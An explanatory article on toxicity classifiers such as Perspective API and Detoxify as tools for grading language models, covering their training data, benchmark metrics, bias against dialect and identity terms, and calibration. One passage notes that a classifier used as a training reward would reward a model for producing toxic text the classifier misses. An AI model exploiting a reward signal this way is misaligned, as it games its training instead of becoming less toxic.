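# Toxicity classifiers as evaluation instruments: Detoxify, multilingual outputs and use as training rewards

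## What toxicity classifiers are and why language models are graded with them

A toxicity classifier is a small machine-learning model that gives a text one or more scores between 0 and 1 for how rude, hateful or threatening it seems. Websites were the first to use these classifiers, to help sort readers' comments. Since 2020 researchers have also used them to measure how often language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce offensive text. Perspective API, a free online service from Google's unit Jigsaw, was the standard tool for most of a decade. Detoxify, from the content-moderation company Unitary, is the best-known open alternative, which anyone can download and run.

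Suppose a language model continues a prompt with "I am tired of writing this stupid essay". A script passes the sentence to Detoxify, which returns a toxicity score of 0.997. The researcher has already set a threshold above which a text counts as toxic, and 0.5 is a common choice. The score is above the threshold, so the script adds one to the model's count of toxic outputs without anyone reading the sentence. The model's toxicity rate is that count divided by the total number of sentences. Without the word "stupid", the sentence scores 0.0005 and is not counted as toxic. Both scores come from Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, where the company gives them as a warning about its own product.

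Whether the flag was right depends on the definition of toxicity. In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of the conversation. Detoxify learned from comments that people had labelled using much the same definition. A complaint about an essay hardly fits it. The table lists that sentence with three others. The last score comes from *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse*, a launch-day report for which Roberts (2017) tried out phrases in Perspective.

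| Text | Classifier | Score | Flagged at 0.5? | Judged by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Women are not as smart as men." | Detoxify | 0.914 | Yes | Toxic: a true positive |
| "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" | Detoxify | 0.997 | Yes | Harmless: a false positive |
| "I am tired of writing this essay" | Detoxify | 0.0005 | No | Harmless: a true negative |
| "nice work, libtard" | Perspective, 2017 | 0.04 | No | Toxic: a false negative |

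The true positive rate is the share of toxic texts that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Moving the threshold changes both rates, but it can't fix cases where a harmless text scores higher than a toxic one. At a threshold of 0.95, the classifier would pass the sentence about women and still flag the one about the essay.

### From Wikipedia talk pages to Detoxify

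Using a classifier in place of human readers slightly predates Perspective. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) wanted to know how common personal attacks were on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and one another. The 63 million English comments from 2004 to 2015 were far too many to read, so the researchers, from the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, had crowd-workers label about 116,000 of them to train a classifier, with at least ten workers on each comment. Only 0.9% of the comments in a random sample were attacks, which gave the classifier few examples to learn from. The researchers therefore added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those were attacks.

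They then trained a simple model on short sequences of characters. By two measures, it predicted the verdict of a separate group of workers about as well as the pooled judgement of three workers did. One measure was the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment. Because the model matched three workers, they used it to label all 63 million comments. However, this was a loose standard, because the workers had agreed only moderately with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

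Wulczyn and his co-authors got their best results by training on the fraction of workers who judged a comment to be an attack, rather than on the majority verdict. A score from such a model predicts that fraction. According to Perspective's documentation, as a user quoted it in a GitHub question about Detoxify, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" would similarly mean that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. The reply said Detoxify's scores were similar and suggested starting with a threshold of 0.7, then adjusting it to the user's tolerance for each kind of error.

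Perspective went public in February 2017. Google's launch post, *When computers learn to swear*, described a system that scored a comment by its similarity to comments people had called toxic, using hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The New York Times, an early partner, had a team reviewing some 11,000 comments a day and could open only about a tenth of its articles to comment. Publishers could decide what a score should trigger. The Coral Project's commenting system used Perspective with a default threshold of 0.8, according to its help page, *Toxic Comments*. If a comment scored above the threshold, the commenter got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version also scored above the threshold, the system held it for a moderator, who saw the score and decided whether to publish it.

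A moderator can dismiss a classifier's false alarm in a minute, but when classifiers grade language models, usually no moderator checks the flags, so false alarms stay in the results.

Users found false alarms early on. Roberts got a very high score for "life's a bitch", and others found that Perspective gave high scores to comments that merely mentioned certain groups. "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, according to Unitary, and "I am a woman who is deaf" scored 77%. In response, Jigsaw released labelled comments and ran three public competitions on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning contests, which are listed on the model page for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*. In 2018, entrants had to build a model that could distinguish threats, obscenity, insults and identity-based hate in Wikipedia comments. The 2019 contest used data from Civil Comments, a commenting service, and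 aimed to reduce the bias around identity terms. In 2020, entrants had to build a classifier that worked in several languages.

Hanu, Thewlis and Haco of Unitary write in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that they could not find any published trained models from these contests. They built one for each contest and released them as Detoxify. The software record, Unitary's *Detoxify* (2020), is dated 11 November 2020.

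### RealToxicityPrompts

Two months earlier, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had put toxicity classifiers to a second use in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measuring how readily a language model produces toxic text. They wanted prompts that resembled what people really write, so they took sentences from a large collection of English web pages, scored them with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale (0 to 0.25, and so on up to 1). This heavily oversamples toxicity, since only 2.1% of the documents in the collection scored 0.5 or more. They then split each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. Perspective scored about 22,000 of these prompts as toxic and about 77,000 as non-toxic.

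For each prompt the model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Perspective scores every one. Two numbers come out. Write N for the number of prompts and t(p, i) for the score of the i-th continuation of prompt p:

- expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σₚ maxᵢ t(p, i)
- toxicity probability = (1/N) × the number of prompts for which maxᵢ t(p, i) ≥ 0.5

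Expected maximum toxicity is the average, over prompts, of the highest score among each prompt's continuations. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or higher. Suppose two prompts have three continuations each, scoring 0.05, 0.10 and 0.62 for the first prompt and 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30 for the second. Expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.62 and 0.30, which is 0.46. Toxicity probability is 0.5, because one of the two prompts produced a toxic continuation. The plain average of all six scores is about 0.2. Some later benchmarks also report that average, including *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor.

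Gehman and colleagues tested OpenAI's first three GPT models and CTRL, a model that writes in the style given by a tag. They used its tags for web text and Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected max. toxicity, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
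| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

These systems date from 2018 to 2020, so the figures are out of date, but the table shows how easy the metrics are to misread. GPT-3's toxicity probability of 0.50 on harmless prompts means that half the prompts drew at least one flagged text in 25 attempts, not that half of its texts were toxic. If every attempt had the same independent chance of being flagged, a chance of 2.7% would produce that figure. False positives also accumulate over the 25 attempts, so with a false positive rate of 1%, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still get a toxicity probability of about 0.22.

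Expected maximum toxicity also depends on the number of texts sampled. With no prompt, the same GPT-2 model scored 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. Later papers have nevertheless changed the settings. *GLaM* (Google, 2021) graded a model on 10,000 of the prompts with 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens, while *PolygloToxicityPrompts* uses 10 continuations of up to 512. Results from these two set-ups and the original should not be combined in one ranking.

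The classifier itself may also be less reliable on text written by language models. Three of the *RealToxicityPrompts* researchers judged samples by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. The correlation between their judgments and Perspective's scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples were small and the judges had built the benchmark, but a drop is what one would expect from a classifier trained on human comments.

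Perspective also changed over time. When researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute rescored the old GPT-3 texts with a later version, the expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62. A new model scored with the later version could therefore have looked clearly less toxic than GPT-3 did in the original results while writing equally toxic text.

### Three jobs for one score

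Researchers grade language models with classifiers mostly because there is too much text for people to rate. A full run of *RealToxicityPrompts* yields about 2.5 million short texts for each model, and ten human readers per text, as in the Wikipedia study, would mean 25 million judgements. Perspective was free and returned a score in about a tenth of a second. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) also attributes its use to habit, because once the big benchmarks had used it, researchers who wanted comparable numbers had to use it too. According to Jigsaw (2021), the service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021, though that figure includes use outside research.

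Grading is one of three uses for a toxicity classifier in developing a language model. Another is filtering training data. Before training, developers score the text they have collected and discard whatever the classifier flags, a practice that Google and DeepMind have both reported. A false positive at this stage removes harmless text from the training data, and people examining the finished model won't see that it is missing.

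Toxicity classifiers can also supply a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. The model writes a text, the classifier scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that texts with a higher reward become more likely. To train a politer model, the reward might be one minus the toxicity score. Errors matter more here than in grading. If a classifier gives low scores to some kind of toxic text, an evaluation will understate the model's toxicity, but training will reward the model for writing that kind of text. A project may use one classifier for several of these purposes, which makes the classifier's mistakes hard to notice from within the project.

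Hartmann and colleagues reviewed how researchers have used Perspective. They searched three academic databases, found 768 records, and ended with 241 papers that used or studied the tool.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for comparison with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
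| Critique of Perspective itself | 18 |

Evaluation and filtering of language models together account for 90 papers, or 37%. That total is more reliable than the division between the two, because one researcher assigned the categories and a language model used as a cross-check agreed with him on the type of use in only 80% of cases. However, a review of the disagreements changed just three labels. The survey has no separate category for use as a training reward, so it doesn't measure how common that is. It also counts only published papers, so it misses what companies do in training but don't publish.

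All of these uses depend on Perspective, whose last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026, and it offers no help with moving to another tool. Its stated reason is that AI has advanced and there is "less demand for a standalone tool" of this sort. Jigsaw has never given researchers a copy of the model to run themselves, so after that date nobody outside the company will be able to score a new text on the old scale or check an old score. To preserve what they could, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including *RealToxicityPrompts*, between May and August 2026 and published them.

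They describe Detoxify as the most used open alternative. A researcher can keep a copy of it and get the same score for the same sentence years later. It has to be the same copy, because Unitary warns that the versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from its own library. Detoxify uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity because its training labels came from Jigsaw's competitions.

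## What Detoxify was trained to recognise, and what it misses in English

Detoxify's score for a comment predicts how a group of crowd-workers would have answered a question about it. Jigsaw collected such answers for its competitions, and the classifiers learned what counts as toxic only from these answers.

### From a rater's answer to a score

Jigsaw turned its definition of toxicity into a question for raters, according to slides on the Data Council conference website. Unitary lists four possible answers: "Very toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to say" and "Not toxic". Raters were meant to choose "Toxic" for a comment that was somewhat likely to make them leave the discussion or give up on sharing their view, and "Very toxic" for a hateful, aggressive or very disrespectful comment that was very likely to do so.

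For Civil Comments, the data for the 2019 competition, Jigsaw labelled each comment's toxicity as the fraction of raters who considered it toxic, as Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus* explains. A comment that seven out of ten raters called toxic is labelled 0.7. Most comments had between 3 and 10 raters, out of a pool of almost 9,000, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*.

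This fraction measures agreement among raters, not severity. A mildly rude comment that all ten raters call toxic gets a label of 1.0, while a comment that five find vile and five find harmless gets 0.5. A separate label for severe toxicity partly compensates for this. The 2018 competition gave only a yes or no for each label, which hides how divided the raters were. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) collected new labels for 1,983 posts from that competition and kept each annotator's answer separate. They concluded that five annotations per post were enough to capture meaningful disagreement and help distinguish it from labelling mistakes.

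Before the classifier scores a comment such as "I am tired of writing this stupid essay", a tokeniser splits it into words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each one with a number. Common words stay whole, while rare words and misspellings break into fragments. The original classifier's tokeniser also converts everything to lower case, so writing in capitals doesn't affect the score.

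The numbers go into an encoder, a neural network that builds a representation of each token from the tokens on both sides of it. Google and Facebook had already trained the encoders on large amounts of unlabelled text, and Unitary trained them further on the labelled comments. The encoders take at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so the end of a long chatbot answer may not affect its score.

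The encoder condenses the whole comment into a list of 768 numbers, h. For each label k, the classifier multiplies these numbers by a set of weights wₖ, adds up the results together with a constant bₖ, and uses a sigmoid function to convert the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

- zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ
- pₖ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₖ))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5. The essay sentence scored 0.997, which corresponds to a sum of about 5.8. Without "stupid", it scored 0.0005, which corresponds to about −7.6, so that one word changed the sum by more than 13. Each label has its own sigmoid, so the scores don't have to add up to 1, and a comment can score highly as both a threat and an insult.

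Training compares each score p with its label y, using a measure of error called binary cross-entropy:

- loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For a comment with a label of 0.7, the loss is 1.19 if the classifier outputs 0.2, 0.61 if it outputs 0.7, and 1.39 if it outputs 0.99. The loss is lowest when the output p equals the label y. Training adjusts the weights, including those inside the encoder, to reduce the loss over all the comments. With fractions as labels, a model therefore does best by predicting the share of raters who would object to a comment. The formula does not include their reasons for objecting. If a word often occurs in comments that raters called toxic, giving it weight lowers the loss, even if the word was not what offended them.

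### Three classifiers and three different tests

Unitary gives the following details and scores for the three classifiers.

| Classifier | Base model | Training data | Labels | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | bert-base-uncased | Wikipedia comments | toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult, identity hate | Mean AUC over the six labels | 0.986 |
| unbiased | roberta-base | Civil Comments | toxicity, severe toxicity, obscene, threat, insult, identity attack, sexually explicit | Overall AUC combined with AUCs for nine identities | 0.936 |
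| multilingual | xlm-roberta-base | Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments | Same as unbiased, since October 2021 | AUC for toxicity only | 0.917 |

The scores in the last column can't be used to rank the three classifiers, because the tests used different comments and different metrics. The original classifier's score is an average over six labels, the unbiased classifier's score includes a penalty for treating some identities worse than others, and the multilingual classifier's score covers one label in several languages. The multilingual score also comes from the validation set, comments that the organisers supplied for checking models during development, because the labels of the real test set weren't public. An early version of the multilingual classifier scored 0.897 on the test set.

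The original classifier scored within about 0.002 of the winner of its competition, and the unbiased one within about 0.011 of the winner of its own. Detoxify is therefore close to the best that entrants achieved on these comments with these labels. The winners had combined several models, while Unitary wanted something simple to use. Unitary notes that it tested the models mostly on the competitions' own test sets, and that they are likely to behave unexpectedly on other text.

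Each name in the first column also refers to more than one model. According to the library's Unitary page, Unitary replaced the unbiased classifier in September 2021 with a version that was trained on data from the first two competitions and scored 0.937, and a month later it released a new multilingual version that scored 0.921 on the test set. The original and unbiased classifiers also have smaller versions. Since the Hugging Face copies give different results from the library, a paper that mentions only "Detoxify unbiased" doesn't identify which model produced its numbers.

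### The metric behind the unbiased classifier

The 2019 competition dealt with a problem in the training data, where comments that mentioned certain identities were toxic more often than average. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Jigsaw had raters mark which identities were mentioned in 450,000 of the 1.8 million comments. Overall, 8% of comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned gay people and 21% of those that mentioned transgender people. A classifier can therefore lower its loss by treating the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, which makes it score harmless comments containing the word too high.

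The overall AUC barely registers this mistake, since only about 11,000 comments had the label for gay people. Borkan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, therefore proposed three further AUCs for each identity:

- **Subgroup AUC** uses only comments that mention the identity. A low value means that the classifier can't distinguish the toxic ones from the harmless ones.
- **BPSN AUC** ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that mention the identity with toxic comments that don't. It is low if harmless mentions get scores that are too high, which leads to false positives.
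- **BNSP AUC** ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic comments that mention the identity with harmless comments that don't. It is low if toxic mentions get scores that are too low, which leads to false negatives.

The competition combined these into one number. The formula is easiest to find in the grading code of MLE-bench, a benchmark that reuses Kaggle competitions to test AI systems. In what follows, m(g) is one of the three AUCs for identity g. The nine identities are male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, black, white, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness.

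- M(m) = [(1/9) × Σ m(g)^(−5)]^(−1/5), with the sum over the nine identities
- final score = 0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × M(subgroup) + 0.25 × M(BPSN) + 0.25 × M(BNSP)

M is an average weighted heavily towards the lowest values. Suppose a classifier has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for eight identities and 0.60 for the ninth. The ordinary average is 0.91, but M is 0.83. An entrant couldn't make up for poor results on one group with slightly better results on the other eight.

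Unitary changed the unbiased classifier's training to suit this metric. The classifier also had to predict which identities a comment mentioned, and errors in its toxicity score counted more when the comment mentioned one. Predicting "mentions a gay person" and "is toxic" separately was meant to make the model less likely to confuse them.

Borkan and colleagues tested their metrics on the first and sixth versions of Perspective. Jigsaw had added harmless comments about certain identities to the sixth version's training data. One test used 77,000 artificial sentences built from templates and 50 identity terms. In the first version, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, which means a harmless sentence containing the word outscored a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. In the sixth version, the AUC was 0.91. It also rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for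 "lesbian". On real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to those under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most data. Scores didn't improve for comments mentioning black or Asian people, for which Jigsaw had added no data.

A model can also have a high AUC when its scores for one group are shifted. For "black", the sixth version of Perspective had a perfect BPSN AUC of 1.0 in the artificial test. Another of the paper's measures implies that a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a harmless sentence without it in about 82% of random pairs. The ranking was still correct because the toxic sentences scored even higher. But with a fixed threshold such as 0.5, such a shift could produce more false positives for one group than for others, and the competition metric wouldn't show it. The metric also doesn't cover transgender people, or any group that raters recognise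 by how its members write rather than what they write about.

### What the raters' answers can establish

The definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the annotation scheme accepted either condition alone, so the classifiers learned something broader than the published definition. The answer options on Unitary's page don't quite support this, since they join the two conditions much as the definition does. But raters gave a single answer covering both conditions, and the label doesn't record which one they had in mind. Most raters probably judged mainly by rudeness, because they could see it in the text but had to imagine leaving a discussion they had never taken part in.

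Whether rude comments drive people away is open to dispute. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others, in which people spent less time on social media after the researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. They also cite a study in which toxic conversations on Twitter attracted more replies than others. In both cases, some users could still have left in disgust while others stayed to argue. The results suggest that the effect depends on the reader, which makes it hard to treat as a property of the comment.

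Readers also differ in what they call toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 people rate comments for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), and raters disagreed to some degree on 85% of the comments. People who had experienced harassment themselves were more likely to call a comment toxic. A label of 0.5 could therefore mean that everyone found a comment borderline, or that one group found it plainly offensive and another saw nothing wrong. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw hasn't documented who Perspective's raters were, so outsiders can't check whose standards the scores reflect.

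When researchers use the score for a different concept, the results can be very poor. Hartmann and colleagues report a 2025 study by Gervais and others, who had people code tweets by members of the US Congress for political incivility and then compared the codes with Perspective's scores. They measured agreement with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil) and recall (the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags):

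- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. Perspective's best F1 at any threshold was 0.33, which it would get, for example, if a third of the tweets it flagged were uncivil and it found a third of all the uncivil tweets. F1 also depends on how common incivility is. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would also score 0.33.

This result shows that Perspective's toxicity scores were a bad substitute for human judgements of incivility. Perspective may still have detected toxicity well, because a politician can be uncivil without using rude words, for instance by calling opponents illegitimate in formal language. The study didn't test Detoxify, but Detoxify's labels follow the same definition of toxicity, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to do much better.

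### Swear words, identities and dialect

The most direct evidence on Detoxify in English comes from Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*. They tested Detoxify's standard and unbiased classifiers alongside Perspective, mainly to see how the three score African-American English, a dialect with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. The table gives the scores for three pairs of sentences they consider comparable.

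| Sentence | Perspective | Detoxify | Detoxify unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" | 0.24 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The same in dialect, with a form of the n-word for "friends" | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| "I can't forget you" | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "Cant fuhgit you" | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| "You're white" | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| "You're black" | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

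With a threshold of 0.5, both Detoxify classifiers would flag an affectionate message because of its spelling. In the last pair, the unbiased classifier does much better than the standard one on "You're white" but only slightly better on "You're black", so the gap between the two sentences' scores is larger than with the standard one. Three pairs are too few to show how often such results occur, and someone who writes only "You're black" to a stranger may well be hostile. Still, the 2019 competition was supposed to improve this kind of comparison.

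**Profanity.** Unitary warns that even the unbiased classifier is likely to score a comment with swear words or insults as toxic whatever its tone, including when it is joking or self-deprecating. Resende and colleagues fitted a regression on 500 tweets to find which features went with higher toxicity scores. Swear words had the largest coefficient for all three classifiers, at 0.86 for Perspective, 0.95 for Detoxify and 1.28 for Detoxify unbiased. Many tweets with swear words really are toxic, so these coefficients don't measure errors, but they do suggest that training against identity bias did not make the classifier less dependent on swear words.

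*Suum Cuique* (2022) gives examples where the dependence leads to errors by Perspective. Two African American annotators judged "aw damn im so sorry sis that is the worst" and "i would have ghosted his ass so fast" to be acceptable, but Perspective scored them 0.78 and 0.94. The paper lists these comments because the classifiers or other annotators had disagreed with the two annotators, so they illustrate a type of error but don't show how common it is.

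**Dialect.** To study more than single sentences, Resende and colleagues measured how much African-American English each text contained. They transcribed a dictionary of the dialect with more than 1,800 entries and counted how many of its expressions occurred in each text. The texts were the 500 tweets, subtitles from 634 YouTube film reviews, and transcripts of interviews with African-American and white speakers. The regression estimated the effect of these expressions on toxicity scores while holding other features constant, including swear words and parts of speech.

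| Texts | Perspective | Detoxify | Detoxify unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.22 | 0.18 | not significant |
| YouTube reviews | 0.25 | not significant | 0.13 |
| Interviews | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The numbers are the regression coefficients for dialect expressions, and a positive one means that more expressions went with a higher toxicity score. Perspective showed this effect in all three collections, and each Detoxify classifier showed it in two. On the tweets, where the study reports both effects, dialect had a much smaller effect than swearing. The unbiased classifier reduced the dialect effect on the tweets but not in the interviews. This is plausible because its training rewarded fair treatment of comments *about* black people, not of comments written in their dialect.

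The researchers also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. In 243 such pairs from the interviews, the sentence with the worse score contained more dialect expressions in 77% of pairs and fewer in 12%. In 568 pairs from YouTube, the figures were 48% and 37%. These percentages pool all six tools in the study, three of which measure sentiment rather than toxicity, so they can't be treated as results for Detoxify.

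The study's measure of dialect is noisy. Many entries in the dictionary must also be ordinary English words, because tweets in standard English contained about one expression each, compared with 1.5 in the dialect tweets, and the white interview speakers used slightly more of them than the African-American ones. A noisy count usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, though this one could also pick up informal speech in general. The texts also had no toxicity labels, so false positive rates can't be calculated. The results support the claim that dialect raises Detoxify's scores, but they don't show precisely how many harmless texts cross a threshold as a result.

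Studies of other classifiers have similar findings and help to explain them. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in every classifier.

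In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu and colleagues distinguish two causes of false positives. Crowd-workers misread dialects they don't know as toxic, and a lot of real abuse is aimed at minorities, so words that refer to them often appear in toxic comments. More labelled data of the same kind would fix neither problem. Instructions that mention dialect might reduce the misreading. Adding harmless comments that mention minorities might help with the second problem, as it did for some identities in Perspective.

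Annotators' attitudes also affect the labels. In later work that the review also describes, Sap and colleagues asked annotators about their beliefs and found that those with more racist views tended to flag African-American English as toxic but not anti-black language. Averaging over raters mixes these judgements into the label, so they can no longer be identified.

### Who is speaking, and to whom

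A reclaimed slur is a past or present insult to a group that its members use among themselves without hostility. The same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another. Detoxify receives only the text, so it gives both uses the same score, which will be wrong for one of them. A better encoder or more training data cannot change that unless the text contains clues about the speaker.

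In practice the error mostly affects members of the group. Davidson and colleagues found one form of the n-word in about 2.25% of tweets whose language they associated with black users, and in 0.15% of those they associated with white users. A classifier that flags every tweet with that word will flag about fifteen times as large a share of the first group's tweets. In the porch example, the word and some dialect spelling raised Detoxify's score from 0.001 to 0.61. Hartmann and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 in which Perspective was too strict with reclaimed slurs used by LGBT people, among others.

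Counterspeech (replies that object to abuse) causes similar problems because people often repeat the abuse to reject it. "Don't call her a stupid cow" contains the same insult as the comment it answers. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective was among the tools that have trouble with such replies, and researchers have found counterspeech labelled as hateful. This can affect evaluations of language models, because a chatbot can add to its own toxicity count by explaining why a slur is offensive or by quoting a hateful message while refusing to help with it.

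Implied hatred produces the opposite error. The writer avoids offensive words and relies on the reader to know a stereotype or a coded phrase, so the wording gives the classifier little to detect. Perspective was too strict with what some minorities write, but Hartmann and colleagues report that it also systematically missed implied hatred and underdetected hatred against marginalised groups. In a 2022 study, Mihaljević and Steffen found that it recognised antisemitism only at a very basic level.

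These results concern Perspective. Detoxify can respond to more than offensive words. It gave 0.914 to "Women are not as smart as men", which contains none. Statements of that form were probably common enough in the training comments, and raters objected to them. Hints that depend on outside knowledge are less likely to have left such a clear pattern in comments from the 2000s and 2010s, and coded phrases invented later can't have left any. Implied hatred is therefore a likely weakness of Detoxify, but its extent would have to be measured on Detoxify itself.

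### The defence: a tool for research and moderators

Unitary lists three intended uses for Detoxify: research, further training on carefully built datasets that reflect real-world demographics, and helping moderators find harmful content faster. It presents a high score as a sign of "the potential for toxicity", and a person can then decide whether the text is toxic.

Many of the errors above are tolerable for that purpose, since a moderator can dismiss a false alarm. Resende and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Muralikumar and others in which Perspective's scores predicted people's toxicity judgements well, despite some mistakes. In a 2025 comparison that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective did very poorly on hate speech in realistic conditions but still outperformed the academic models.

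The defence is weaker for missed toxicity, because a moderator who reads only flagged comments never sees toxic comments that scored too low to be flagged. Although evaluating language models counts as research, the defence fits that use badly too, because usually nobody checks what was flagged.

When the same classifier grades two models, its errors cancel out only if both models write about similar subjects in a similar style. Attempts to make a model less toxic can change both its subjects and its style. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind compared an ordinary language model with one trained on data they had strictly filtered with Perspective. They had both models continue prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Of the ordinary model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all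 its continuations. Of the filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word.

As a rough check on the flags, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 34% to be toxic, 32% to be false positives and 34% to be unclear. The sample was small, only one person judged it, and the flags came from Perspective. But if filtering removes clear insults faster than it removes harmless mentions of gay people, false positives will make up a growing share of the remaining flags, and the measured rate will understate how much the model has improved.

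## From scores to toxicity rates: calibration, thresholds and base rates

Evaluation tools turn Detoxify's scores into a toxicity figure in different ways. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, averages the raw scores, and its Studio interface uses Detoxify's unbiased classifier by default. A library from the US health company CVS Health calculates the share of texts scoring above a threshold, known as the toxic fraction, along with the two metrics from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Either method can give the wrong toxicity rate even when the classifier has a high AUC. The average may not match the true share of toxic texts unless the scores behave like probabilities, and the share above a threshold is wrong unless the false positives and missed toxic texts happen to cancel out.

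### Ranking and calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, at every score, the score matches the share of texts that are toxic. For example, 80% of the comments with a score of 0.8 should be toxic. The AUC can't show whether a classifier is calibrated, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks texts. If Unitary halved every score from Detoxify's original classifier, the mean AUC would still be 0.986, but a comment that scored 0.8 would now score 0.4.

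The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts texts into bins by score, compares each bin's mean score with the share of its texts that are toxic, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

- ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |yₘ − sₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of texts in bin m, N is the total, yₘ is the share of toxic texts in the bin and sₘ is their mean score. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers the name "estimated calibration error", since the figure always comes from a sample. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 outputs of a language model:

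| Score | Texts | Mean score | Toxic texts | Share toxic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 850 | 0.04 | 17 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 60 | 0.35 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 40 | 0.65 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The ECE is (850 × 0.02 + 60 × 0.20 + 40 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.25) / 1,000, or about 5.4%. It is low because 850 of the 1,000 texts are in the bottom bin, where the gap is only 0.02. In the two bins above 0.5, which contain all the flagged texts, the scores are too high by 0.25 or more. The survey also defines a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.30 here.

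In this example, 7.5% of the outputs are toxic, the classifier flags 9.0% of all outputs, and the average score is 12.9%. An evaluator could publish either the flagged rate or the average score as the model's toxicity.

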